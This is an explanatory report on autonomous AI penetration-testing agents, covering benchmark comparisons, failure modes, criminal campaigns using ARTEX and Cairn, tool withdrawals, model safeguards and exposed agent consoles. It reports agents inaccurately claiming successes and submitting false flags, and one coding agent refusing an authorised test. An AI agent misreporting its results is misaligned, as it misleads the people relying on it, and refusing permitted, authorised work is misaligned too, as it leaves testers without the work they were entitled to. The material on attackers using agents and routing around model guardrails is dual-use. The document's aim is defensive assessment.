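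Conditions were also easier than usual for both the agents and the people, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Participants had ten hours, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for statistical tests. Results from one network, with one long run per ARTEMIS set-up, cannot show that agents generally outperform nine in ten professionals.

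### Does the framework matter more, or the model?

VXControl's test of its own framework, PentAGI, favoured extra planning and supervision, but developers have an obvious interest in such results. Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source frameworks and reached a less favourable conclusion about elaborate designs.

Every framework in the test used the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, and attempted the same 22 web challenges from the XBOW set twice. A success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. The test also included two simple baselines, the ordinary coding agents Kimi CLI and Claude Code, each with a short prompt and a terminal. Both baselines also ran on DeepSeek, so Claude Code was not using one of Anthropic's own models.

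The baselines scored 72 and 69, ahead of nine of the 13 frameworks. The best framework, CTFSOLVER, scored 88. CyberStrikeAI scored 55, and an autonomous adaptation of the original PentestGPT scored 18.

Some frameworks hindered the model. Tinyctfer, which is also built on Claude Code, made the model write a Python script for tests that the plain baseline could run with a single command. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57 when the researchers removed its store of security knowledge. The store included sample passwords, and the agent kept trying variations of them when it should have looked further. Four of the six frameworks tested both with and without such a store did better without it, one of them by a single point. With only two runs per challenge, small differences are weak evidence, but Cruiser's 15-point gain is harder to dismiss.

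The simple baselines did much worse on the four hard challenges, each scoring 5 out of a possible 40 points. LuaN1aoAgent, which records tasks and evidence in linked graphs, scored 15. Peng and colleagues credit those graphs with preserving early findings until the agent could combine them.

They then gave two of the stronger frameworks different models:

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition |
|---|---|---|
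| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 91 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |

Switching models changed a framework's score by up to 44 points, while switching between these two frameworks changed a model's score by at most 23. Across all 13 frameworks, however, the same DeepSeek model scored from 18 to 88, so a good model can still perform badly in a poor framework.

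The fit between model and framework also matters. GPT-5.2 ranked high on general tests but did badly here, partly because the XBow-Competition framework ends a run whenever the model goes a round without using a tool. GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped to summarise after about 20 rounds, which ended the run with some 80 rounds unused. An operator who upgrades to a newer model without testing it in the same framework could get worse results.

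Deng and colleagues argue that most framework features only compensate for the limits of old models. They ran five frameworks on the full XBOW set and found completion rates of 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. They say the gap between the best and worst frameworks shrank by about half, which is true if the gap is measured relative to the lowest score. In percentage points, it shrank only from 12 to 9.

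Results from Deng and colleagues' own system, PentestGPT v2, also suggest that frameworks still matter. With Claude Opus 4.5, it completed 91% of the XBOW challenges in its best of three trials and 89% on average, while the best older framework reached 60% with the same model. On Game of Active Directory, the five-server practice network, it took control of four servers, while the older frameworks took control of two at most. These margins are large, but Deng and colleagues tested their own system against rivals at default settings, so an independent group should try to reproduce the results.

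Their explanation is that good design should address problems that remain when the model improves. To test this, they added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time to a plain agent running on GPT-5.2. Better tool interfaces raised the XBOW result from 54% to 68%, but the agent still compromised two servers on the practice network. Adding planning and memory brought the total to four.

Lin and colleagues' results support this. A benchmark of short tasks barely showed a difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent that was large on a live network. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, over ten hours and thousands of machines, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent.

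An operator probably gains most from a strong model in a plain framework for a short web test, but planning and memory deserve more attention in a long test across many machines. Many published comparisons change the model and the framework together, so they cannot separate the effects of each. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares the old, advisory PentestGPT running on Kimi K2.5 with the new, autonomous one running on Claude Opus 4.8, and warns that the comparison shows a change in capability but not what caused it.

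### False and unproved findings

*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' claims of success against the evidence. Each of the 20 tasks had a named, publicly documented weakness and a definition of what would count as proof, such as the contents of a particular file. PentestGPT (the advisory version), EnIGMA and the autonomous agent PentestAgent each attempted every task three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1.

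The systems reported success in 132 of 360 runs (37%). Yu and colleagues read all the logs and accepted 69 (19%). In the other 63, the system had guessed the answer, relied on weak evidence or reached the result by an invalid route. Both models are now old, so these figures probably don't describe a current agent, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any success rate based on agents' own reports.

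Peng and colleagues saw the same problem with flags. On one challenge, several agents decoded a string on the home page, got a joke phrase about amateur hackers, and submitted it as the flag. Another agent completed a difficult attack, then mistook its own test text for the flag and stopped. The paper's text says that eight of the 13 frameworks produced false flags, but its table names only six. Some errors came from the framework rather than the model. One program searched the model's output for anything shaped like a flag and submitted a placeholder.

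On real systems, no organiser rejects wrong answers. On the live university network, ARTEMIS wrongly reported that it had logged in with default passwords. It took the server's "OK" code as proof, but the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

ARTEMIS made such mistakes even though it has a module for reproducing findings. In the better set-up, 18% of its submissions were invalid, and in the other, 45% were. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. Yu and colleagues recommend separating the part of a system that attacks from the part that judges success, and basing the judgment on independent evidence. Until such checks work better, a person has to reproduce every finding before it goes into a client's report.

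### Lost context and dead ends

Deng and colleagues read 200 logs of failed runs, 40 from each of five frameworks, to find out why agents fail. In 42% of them, the agent chose a sound approach but lacked a tool or enough information about it, used one wrongly, or misread its output. In the other 58%, the agent had shown it could use its tools but managed the overall attack badly. Some agents lost track of passwords they had found earlier. Others committed to one route too soon, or kept gathering information but never used it.

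Better tools would have fixed a larger share of the failures on short tasks than on long ones. They would have fixed 68% of the failures on XBOW challenges, which usually take one to three steps, but only 21% of those on the practice company network, where attacks take five to ten. To check the effect of better tool use, the researchers gave the original PentestGPT better instructions for its tools, and its XBOW result rose from 27% to 38%.

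Deng and colleagues attribute most of the planning failures to the agent's inability to estimate how hard a route is while following it. PentestGPT v2 estimates this difficulty from how many steps probably remain, how strong the evidence is so far, how full the model's context window is, and how often earlier attempts on the same route succeeded. The agent gathers more information when the estimate is high and attacks when it is low. If a route still looks very hard after three attempts, the agent drops it. Deng and colleagues report that adding such estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27%.

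On one hard practice machine, the original PentestGPT extracted some scrambled passwords and failed 47 times to crack them. The new version gave up on cracking sooner, looked for another way past the login page and found a flaw in how the site compared passwords. On a different machine, the same rule for giving up made it quit too soon. The only way in was through a custom communication protocol with no public documentation, and the agent abandoned that route after three failures because its estimate of whether a route was worth pursuing could not distinguish unfamiliar routes from hopeless ones.

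A large context window helps less than its size suggests. In a test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. Storing notes outside the window helps only if the agent rereads them. Peng and colleagues found that Tinyctfer wrote notes often but reread them in only two of its logs. In one of those cases, the agent followed the note into a long and useless line of attack. Another framework, H-Pentest, condensed its history as soon as it passed 6,400 tokens, and so lost early clues before it could use them.

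### Weaknesses that agents miss

An average success rate can hide poor results on whole classes of weakness. *AWE* (2026) tested three older models in the same agent against a practice web application. All three succeeded every time at a simple form of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a web page run the attacker's code. Their results differed sharply on weaknesses that required several rounds of inference.

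Some of these gaps remain with stronger models. PentestGPT v2 failed nine of the 104 XBOW challenges in its best trial. Four required extracting data through tiny differences in response time, and the other five required an unusual combination of attacks. In Peng and colleagues' tests, even Claude Opus 4.6 failed a hard challenge that depended on sending requests at almost the same moment.

ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces on the university network. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS reached the same page but had difficulty operating it, reported two minor faults in its settings and moved on. ARTEMIS did better than the professionals with an old server-management page that modern browsers would not open because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up on the page, but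 ARTEMIS connected from the command line and found a serious weakness.

Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. It found each of them at least once when the hints were detailed enough. This suggests that the agent could carry out the attacks but had not noticed where to try them. A tester who knows the client's systems could therefore improve an agent's results considerably by telling it where to look.

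### Variation, cost and damage

Two runs of the same agent against the same target can end differently. In the 400-run experiment, the Claude Sonnet model succeeded at one database attack in 69 of its 100 runs. At that rate, two independent runs would have different outcomes about 43% of the time, so a single run that finds no vulnerability is weak evidence that a system is secure.

The models' ranking in that experiment also depended on the step. Gemini Flash-Lite listed the files on a server in 85 runs but read the credentials stored there in only 2. A small Qwen model, which an operator could run locally, listed the files in 79 runs and read the credentials in 60. All four models tested were old or small, and stronger ones may vary less.

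Deng and colleagues report median costs, for the model alone, of $0.18 for an XBOW challenge, $4.20 for a practice machine and $28.50 for the five-server network, where the test took about three hours. Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 needed about a third as many tokens as DeepSeek to reach the same result on the easy and medium challenges, but still cost more overall. Its price per token was roughly 20 times higher for input and 60 times higher for output.

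Reviewing an agent's output can cost more than running the agent. Peng and colleagues spent over $2,500 on models for the whole study, and more than 15 people then took over four months to review about 1,500 logs. A commercial tester would check the findings rather than every log, but would still spend time trying to reproduce each one, including the false ones.

Benchmarks barely measure the damage agents do, because researchers restore the target after every run. An agent that crashes a practice server while capturing the flag can get the same score as one that leaves it intact. Lin and colleagues explain that on a live system, a large scan can slow or stop a service, and a careless database test can change or delete records. They observed no unsafe actions by any participant, but someone was always watching and could stop the agent, so their study doesn't measure how often an unattended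 agent would break something.

### What newer models have improved, and what remains for testers

Newer models have reduced some of these limits. One of Peng and colleagues' challenges required the agent to combine several weaknesses. With DeepSeek V3.2, only 5 of 30 runs completed the attack, and three of the simpler frameworks never did. With Claude Opus 4.6, those three frameworks completed it reliably, without the special memory structures that had helped other frameworks. Stronger models also more consistently exploited a documented flaw that DeepSeek had usually identified but failed to exploit.

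False findings have been harder to eliminate. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both submitted false flags on the challenge with the joke phrase. Yu and colleagues also found that switching to a stronger model improved results unevenly.

Most of the figures in this section come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the newest models with detailed results date from early 2026, so the figures probably understate what a current agent can break into. Predictions may also be out of date. Deng and colleagues judged that fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant", citing new kinds of attack, deceptive defences such as decoy servers, and engagements that last for weeks. They based that on models that have since been replaced, and nobody has yet published a comparable test of the latest ones on a live network.

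Agents already do some parts of the job better than people. ARTEMIS ran up to eight workers at once and assigned one to each promising lead as soon as it appeared, while one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Broad searches, repeated checks and minor leads are therefore sensible work to give an agent.

Testers still have to decide whether a finding is real and how much it matters to the client. They are also better than agents at following up a finding. The strongest professionals in Lin and colleagues' study used a weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit it and move on. If the agent reports nothing, a tester has to find out whether it examined the important systems properly, and may need to run it again or test those systems by hand.

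## How have attackers used these tools, and has withdrawing them helped?

Attackers have used ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI in real intrusions. Many of the failures that make an agent unreliable for a paying client matter less to a criminal, who can drop a false lead and move on to the next target. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October 2026, and the company that owned CyberStrikeAI withdrew it in November. Copies of both are still available, and nobody has published evidence that the withdrawals reduced attacks.

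### ARTEX, from release to the FBI's warnings

Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI notice of 13 November reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) puts the release in August, but Cisco Talos also gives July. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is a rough sign of interest but doesn't show how many of them ran it.

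The developer took the project off GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. The developer had intended it for authorised tests within a defined scope and, according to Greig, denied responsibility for crimes others committed with it.

The FBI's November notice lists ten affected industries, including banking and law. In one campaign, financially motivated attackers broke into South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another campaign was a supply chain attack, in which intruders reach a supplier's customers through the supplier. It affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service from a maker of IT management software.

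Reports of the ConnectWise case differ on whether the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 tenants or tried to sign in to them. A tenant is one customer's separate area in a shared online service. gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, reported on 17 November that the attack "enabled access to" that many tenants. According to the text that Salina Post printed two days later, the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". The FBI may have corrected its notice in between, although neither outlet mentions a change. An attempted sign-in can fail, so 2,250 is not a reliable count of customers whose systems the attackers entered.

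When the FBI describes ARTEX's workers in the notice as "super intelligence (SI) agents", it means ordinary language-model agents and isn't claiming that they exceed human ability. US agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.

Talos links ARTEX mainly to financially motivated criminals and to groups connected with China. According to Greig, Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed actors, and Amazon found several groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. Those groups used the stolen credentials to pay for the model that searched for more. Attackers also reportedly used ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

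The FBI published a second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), on 5 December, almost two months after the withdrawal. It treats ARTEX as one example of a wider move towards largely automated attacks, and describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement.

### The Cairn campaign

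The Cairn case gives a rare view of how attackers use these agents. Starting around 2 October, NorForge researcher Snorre Fagerland found about two dozen Cairn installations that criminals had left open to the internet, which let him watch their agents work (*Inside Cairn*). One operator stole a large set of credit card data, and another tried to use agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports at least three separate attackers.

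The busiest attacker was a Chinese-speaking operator who began on 25 September and targeted shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Reuters reported the campaign in *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which appears in Claims Journal. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated that using the models cost about $5,000.

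| Measure | Calculation | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 ÷ 1,200 | 8%, or one in twelve |
| Model cost per attempt | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | $4.20 |
| Model cost per breach | $5,000 ÷ 100 | $50 |

These figures are rough because both counts are minimums, and one is of companies while the other is of sites. Some attempts may still have been running when Reuters took the count. The $50 covers the failed attempts as well as the successful one, but not servers or the operator's time.

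The operator gained mostly from persistence and from running many attacks at once. Only 8% of attempts succeeded, but at about $4 each, the operator could afford eleven failures for every success. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so a hundred of them add up to some 2,300 hours of work. The campaign had lasted only about three weeks, or 500 hours, so on average four or five of the attacks that eventually succeeded must have been running at any moment, along with those that failed.

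The records have several gaps:

- **Stolen data.** Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the operator took.
- **Depth of access.** Control of a website doesn't necessarily lead to a company's internal network. The home-appliance maker SharkNinja said the operator had reached only a standalone product-support site.
- **Confirmation.** The farm-equipment maker Deere acknowledged an incident but had no indication that anyone accessed sensitive information. Cummins, which makes engines, was investigating a report about a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the other victims on the list did not reply to Reuters.
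- **Comparison.** Nobody knows how many of the same sites an ordinary automated scanner, or a patient person, would have broken into.

Reuters identified the victims from Cairn's own activity records, which may include false successes. If only about half of the recorded successes were real, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the rate would fall to about 4% and the cost per breach would rise to about $100, which is still cheap for an attacker.

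The sample is also unrepresentative. Fagerland could watch only operators who had failed to secure their own installations, and more careful operators may work differently. A shop owner can't treat the 8% as the chance that an agent would break into their site, because the operator chose the targets and the records don't show how.

Fagerland was impressed by some of the agents' work. One found no weakness in a large company's main application, so it looked for the company's less prominent systems and spent hours on one before reporting success. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters, referring to beginners who run other people's tools without understanding them.

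### Familiar weaknesses, found faster

Government agencies mostly see attacks from the victim's side. The British and Swiss cybersecurity centres (both abbreviated NCSC) and Italy's national agency (ACN) all issued warnings on 24 November. They broadly agree that agents mainly exploit weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix.

Britain's warning appeared in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but according to Martin, it judged that none of the weaknesses were new and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* lists default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws as examples of such weaknesses. Constantin's *Swiss cyber chief* (2026) quotes the agency's director, Florian Schütz, as saying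 that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. In Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026), the ACN's head, Andrea Quacivi, makes a similar appeal to executives, saying that outdated technology with unfixed flaws could now prove fatal.

Familiar weaknesses can still do serious damage when combined. CSIRT Italia, the ACN's incident-response team, observed agents linking several low-impact flaws into a complex attack, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The FBI therefore recommends first fixing flaws on a path to critical systems and sensitive data, which may include some that a scanner rates as minor, rather than simply fixing flaws in order of severity.

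The FBI also found that ARTEX works well against systems that get less attention than a company's main applications, such as supplier portals, old services and tools for sales staff. Fagerland's example from Cairn fits this finding. An agent can check every neglected system, so an organisation can no longer rely on attackers overlooking them.

Google's findings suggest that some of the threat also comes from new weaknesses. Its researchers believe that a Russian-speaking group carried out the first attack in which AI handled every stage without human help. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's custom system built its attacks from newly published security fixes. Organisations that wait weeks to install updates are more exposed to such a system. However, after two flaws in the web language PHP became public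 on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared within days, and most did not work.

Google also counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the software's maker knew of them. The monthly average was 11 earlier in 2026 and 8 in 2025. The increase coincides with the spread of AI tools, but Otto doesn't report how many of the 22 flaws attackers found with AI, so the increase doesn't measure what agents contributed.

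#### Speed and noise

The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reports a similar warning from CSIRT Italia that agents can compromise many systems within a few hours. According to CyberInsider, Google traced one criminal who used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in less than six hours. These are striking cases that agencies picked out, so they don't conflict with the Cairn campaign, where a typical success took 23 hours.

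The FBI, the British NCSC and Google all say that agents usually send many requests, often in quick succession, and leave plenty of traces in a network's records. The NCSC considers current frameworks easy to detect. But in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Amazon executives say that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. CSIRT Italia has also seen agents adapt during an attack to get past protective software.

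Detection alone may not be enough, because an alert at the start of a three-hour intrusion is of little use if nobody reads it until the next morning. The FBI now recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with a person reviewing the decision afterwards. Organisations that do this will sometimes lock out legitimate users, including their own authorised testers.

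Agencies know only about attacks that somebody noticed, so their reports probably make agents look easier to detect than they are. The British NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect.

#### Success rates from the victims' side

In its first notice, the Swiss NCSC said that every AI-agent attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later, Schütz reported five attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targets operated critical infrastructure, and attackers breached two of those. None of the incidents caused significant disruption, according to EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026).

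Four out of five is much higher than the Cairn campaign's one in twelve, but the Swiss agents weren't necessarily better. Victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, which looks like any other unwanted traffic. Fagerland's records from the attacker's side include failures, so they are the better guide to how often agents succeed, despite their other gaps.

Attackers have also used agents after getting in by other means. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The Hacker News reports that the intruders used CyberStrikeAI to go from exploring a network they had already entered to controlling a whole domain. Google observed Cairn and PentAGI in activity aimed at a US aerospace organisation and at targets across Asia.

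### Has withdrawal helped?

Public concern about CyberStrikeAI began long before its withdrawal. Team Cymru, a firm that monitors internet traffic, assessed in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that the tool's developer had some ties to the Chinese government. By 4 March 2026, CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026) had linked the tool to whoever broke into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, which companies use to protect their networks.

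ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September. About two months later, on 26 November, it discontinued the open version. This was nearly nine months after the CSO Online article, and the project had by then gained more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars on GitHub. Attackers had ignored a warning on the project page to test only systems they owned or had permission to test.

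Deleting a project from GitHub doesn't delete its public forks. Some were still available on 30 November, when The Hacker News checked. The number of forks overstates the number of active versions, since many people copy a project and never change it, but attackers need only one working copy. ThreatBook warned users to question whether the surviving copies were safe, which is a concern for authorised testers too.

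The FBI similarly concluded that forks, adapted versions and archived copies of ARTEX remained in circulation, along with a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. ThreatBook's *News Releases* (2026) also announces a commercial replacement, CyberStrikeAI Pro. Sellers could restrict paid editions to customers they have vetted, but neither the FBI nor ThreatBook, in its announcement, says whether buyers are vetted.

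Attacks with these tools continued after the withdrawals, and the Swiss NCSC found that the number of frameworks reachable from the internet almost doubled between October and late November. That total includes frameworks run by legitimate users, and it might have grown faster if ARTEX had stayed available. The effect of ThreatBook's decision is even harder to judge, because it came only nine days before the FBI's second warning.

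Withdrawing a tool may hinder attackers more over time, because the remaining copies no longer receive the original developer's improvements and new users have to choose between strangers' versions. But anyone who keeps a fork can maintain it, and the underlying models improve without any change to the framework. So far, withdrawal has probably inconvenienced attackers slightly and careful testers more, since the testers lose the version they had most reason to trust.

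Attackers can also change tools. The British NCSC named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention, but it also listed five others and said that "different tools come and go". If an organisation searched its records only for signs of ARTEX, its defence would soon be outdated.

### The case for open release

Developers of open frameworks argue that defenders need to test their own systems as attackers would, and the agencies' advice partly supports this. The Swiss NCSC recommends regular penetration tests. The FBI says that an occasional test measures how well a network resists attackers working at human speed, and suggests automated testing to find weaknesses before automated attackers do. For an organisation that can't afford a manual test, a free framework may be the only realistic way to follow that advice.

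Neither agency recommends open-source tools specifically, and a commercial service could meet the same need. The benefit also depends on whether organisations fix what their tests find. There is no public count of the weaknesses that defenders have fixed using open frameworks. Clients keep test results confidential, while agencies and security firms publicise attacks, so the harm is more visible than the benefit, regardless of which is larger.

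Open code also lets people inspect a framework whose maker they don't trust. Testers can check where it sends client data, and defenders can study the traces it leaves before anyone uses it against them. Research such as Peng and colleagues' comparison of frameworks also depends on open code, although attackers can read the results too.

### The case for restriction

The best-supported argument for restricting these tools is that they let attackers operate at scale. One operator gave Cairn fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and its agents targeted more than 1,200 sites. The FBI warns that small groups can now run many intrusions at once. Talos judges that the open release of ARTEX and the continued availability of copies "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups.

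The evidence that agents let unskilled people carry out serious attacks is weaker. The FBI states that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations, but the known cases don't test this claim well. Although the Cairn operator's instructions were short, they outlined preferred methods of intrusion, which suggests some knowledge of hacking. State-backed groups also used ARTEX, but they already had skilled staff.

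According to the British NCSC, the tools give a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. This is compatible with the FBI's claim, because a beginner may gain abilities that other attackers already had. Only a case with a demonstrably inexperienced operator would show how much the framework contributed.

Attackers and defenders also don't benefit equally from the same tool. An attacker can accept eleven failed attempts, crash a server and ignore false findings. An authorised tester has to get permission, avoid damage and reproduce each result, and then somebody has to repair the system. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the British NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. More constructively, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says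 that defenders can't use AI as attackers do but can still do a lot to benefit from it.

### Would attackers manage without the frameworks?

Restricting a tool works only if attackers can't easily replace it. For short web attacks, they probably can, since ordinary coding agents did better than most specialised frameworks in Peng and colleagues' tests. Claims Journal reports that Russian-speaking extortionists have already used Cursor, a commercial coding tool, to break into seven organisations. The Russian-speaking group that Google described built its own system.

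Long campaigns depend more on planning and memory, and an attacker without an open framework would have to build the software for both. Restricting the best frameworks might therefore slow less capable groups in larger intrusions but do little to stop attacks on single websites.

Both withdrawals came after the tools had been widely copied, so they show only whether a developer can take a tool back, not whether earlier restrictions could work. A developer could release a framework to known testers first and publish it later, or publish the parts needed for research and hold back those that automate attacks on many targets. No one has tried either approach with a major framework and measured the outcome. Some independent testers would lose access, and attackers might be delayed only briefly if others built an equivalent.

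On present evidence, developers who worry about misuse should decide before publishing what to withhold. It is still uncertain whether open release does more good than harm, because evidence of how much it helps defenders is missing.

### Safeguards in the models

A framework can do little without a model, so the model's provider may also be able to limit misuse. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they also watch for suspicious use and close accounts. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google's responses include strengthening model defences and disrupting attackers' accounts.

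Attackers can choose a different model, though. ARTEX works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in installations controlled by attackers, predominantly those in the DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI attributes this to their capabilities, relatively low cost, and "lack of observable guardrails" in penetration-testing work.

The published account doesn't give enough detail to separate the three reasons. If attackers mainly wanted to avoid refusals, other providers' safeguards have had some effect, even if they only pushed attackers towards a weaker model. The safeguards may have made little difference if attackers mainly wanted a low price. In either case, a cheap model was good enough for many intrusions, so safeguards on the most advanced models would not have prevented them.

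The published account of the Cairn campaign doesn't show how much of the work, if any, an Anthropic model did. The operator appeared to be using a mixture of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code can also run on other companies' models, as it did in Peng and colleagues' tests, so its use here doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's safeguards failed.

Providers also can't be sure who is behind an account. The British NCSC mentions illegal resellers of model access, and Amazon found attackers using stolen keys. Google described an intruder who used a leaked access token to set up AI services in a victim's cloud account. To the provider, that activity would at first have seemed to come from an established customer. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, there is no account to close.

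Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. An attacker and a tester with a signed contract can make the same request, and the model usually receives only the text. Claude Code, for example, refused to take part in Lin and colleagues' authorised test.

### Verified access for professionals

Some providers have tried to solve that problem by checking who the user is. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI TAC Program Expands Defender Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, through which OpenAI verifies defenders' identities and gives them different levels of access to its models. OpenAI expanded the programme in April 2026 alongside GPT-5.4-Cyber. Such a scheme lets a provider be stricter with the general public without shutting out every legitimate tester.

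Anthropic was more restrictive that month, giving a preview of Claude Mythos only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing because it considered the model's hacking ability a misuse risk. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), also mentions public reports that three people gained unauthorised access to the model.

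Verified access could give defenders an advantage if the restricted models are better than those attackers can get. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly outscored DeepSeek V3.2 in Peng and colleagues' comparison, but both models are older now, and the gap may be different today. Defenders would also have to use the advantage quickly, because open-weight models improve too.

These schemes work well with open frameworks because researchers can still inspect and compare the code while the provider controls access to the strongest model. But a freelance tester or a small charity may find it harder to prove a professional need than a large security firm would, and a tester who must keep client data on local machines can't use a model that runs only on the provider's servers.

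Identity checks also give the provider little information about what a verified user is allowed to attack. A genuine professional can enter the wrong address or exceed a client's permission, and the provider normally has no copy of the contract. Verification makes the account's key more attractive to thieves, because the key may allow requests that the provider refuses to others. An operator with this access should therefore protect the key more carefully than an ordinary one, starting by keeping it where the agent's own tools can't reach it.

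## What happens when an agent's console is open to the internet?

A stranger who opens an unprotected console can read the operator's work and may be able to give the agents orders. The console is the web page where an operator sets targets, follows the agents' progress and reads their findings. Operators run it on their own laptops or on rented servers with public addresses. The criminals behind the Cairn campaign left theirs open, and so did some apparently legitimate testers.

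### What a console holds during a test

| On the console | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|
| The client's name and network addresses | Learn that a test is under way, which the contract may keep confidential |
| Weaknesses that the client hasn't fixed yet | Break in by the same route |
| Passwords that the operator supplied or the agent found | Log in as a real user without attacking anything |
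| API keys | Use the model, or another paid service, at the operator's expense |
| Controls for starting and steering tasks | Send the agent after a new target |

An agent's console shows much of the information in a penetration test's final report. Testers deliver that report privately when the work is over, but an exposed console lets anyone who finds it read the information before the client has had time to repair anything. An intruder wouldn't need their own agent, because the operator's agent has already found the way in and recorded the steps.

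These records can be very detailed. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike identified the tool ARTEX from configuration files and session histories it recovered from the servers of the attackers who breached South Korean financial institutions. A legitimate tester's files would describe the client in as much detail.

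Losing control of the agent is arguably worse than losing the data, since the damage doesn't depend on what the agent has already found. In Cairn, anyone who can add hints or start projects could turn the agents on a company that never agreed to a test, and the attack would appear in that company's records as coming from the tester's server. The client also faces an extra risk if its security staff have agreed to let the tester's traffic through, as the university's staff did in Lin and colleagues' study, because they may also let through an attack that a stranger ordered.

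### NorForge's investigation

In September 2026, Gambit Security reported that criminals had used Cairn, Strix and another framework, Hermes, against online marketplaces. Such tools often have web consoles, so Snorre Fagerland of NorForge searched for them using two public services that catalogue devices on the internet. Most of the consoles required authorisation, but Cairn's were among the most neglected. The first searches found only a handful of open ones, but more appeared over the following days.

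After setting aside the Cairn panels that were empty, had access protection, or looked like demonstrations or the work of genuine testing firms, Fagerland judged more than 20 to be likely malicious. Their instructions, language and choice of targets showed that several belonged to the same people. He attributed 14 panels, with over 1,100 attack projects between them, to one Chinese-speaking group.

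All the malicious panels seemed to be used for financial crime. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity, but he assumes that state groups know how to secure a dashboard, so they could be running panels that this sample missed.

The panels showed the targets, the weaknesses the agents had found in them, account secrets and API keys, and whether each break-in had succeeded. One operator's task included a login with full administrator rights to the server that received the stolen data. This put the victims at further risk, because anyone else who found a panel could have broken into the same systems or copied the data already stolen. NorForge redacted what it published and withheld the panels' addresses until the panels could be taken down.

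More uncomfortably for professional testers, Fagerland found that "a considerable number" of apparently legitimate red-team operations were open in the same way. He gives no figure, doesn't name the firms, and was judging from what the panels displayed, so we can't tell from this how common the mistake is. But a single open console is enough to put a client at risk, and these firms had presumably promised confidentiality.

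### Which frameworks ask for a login?

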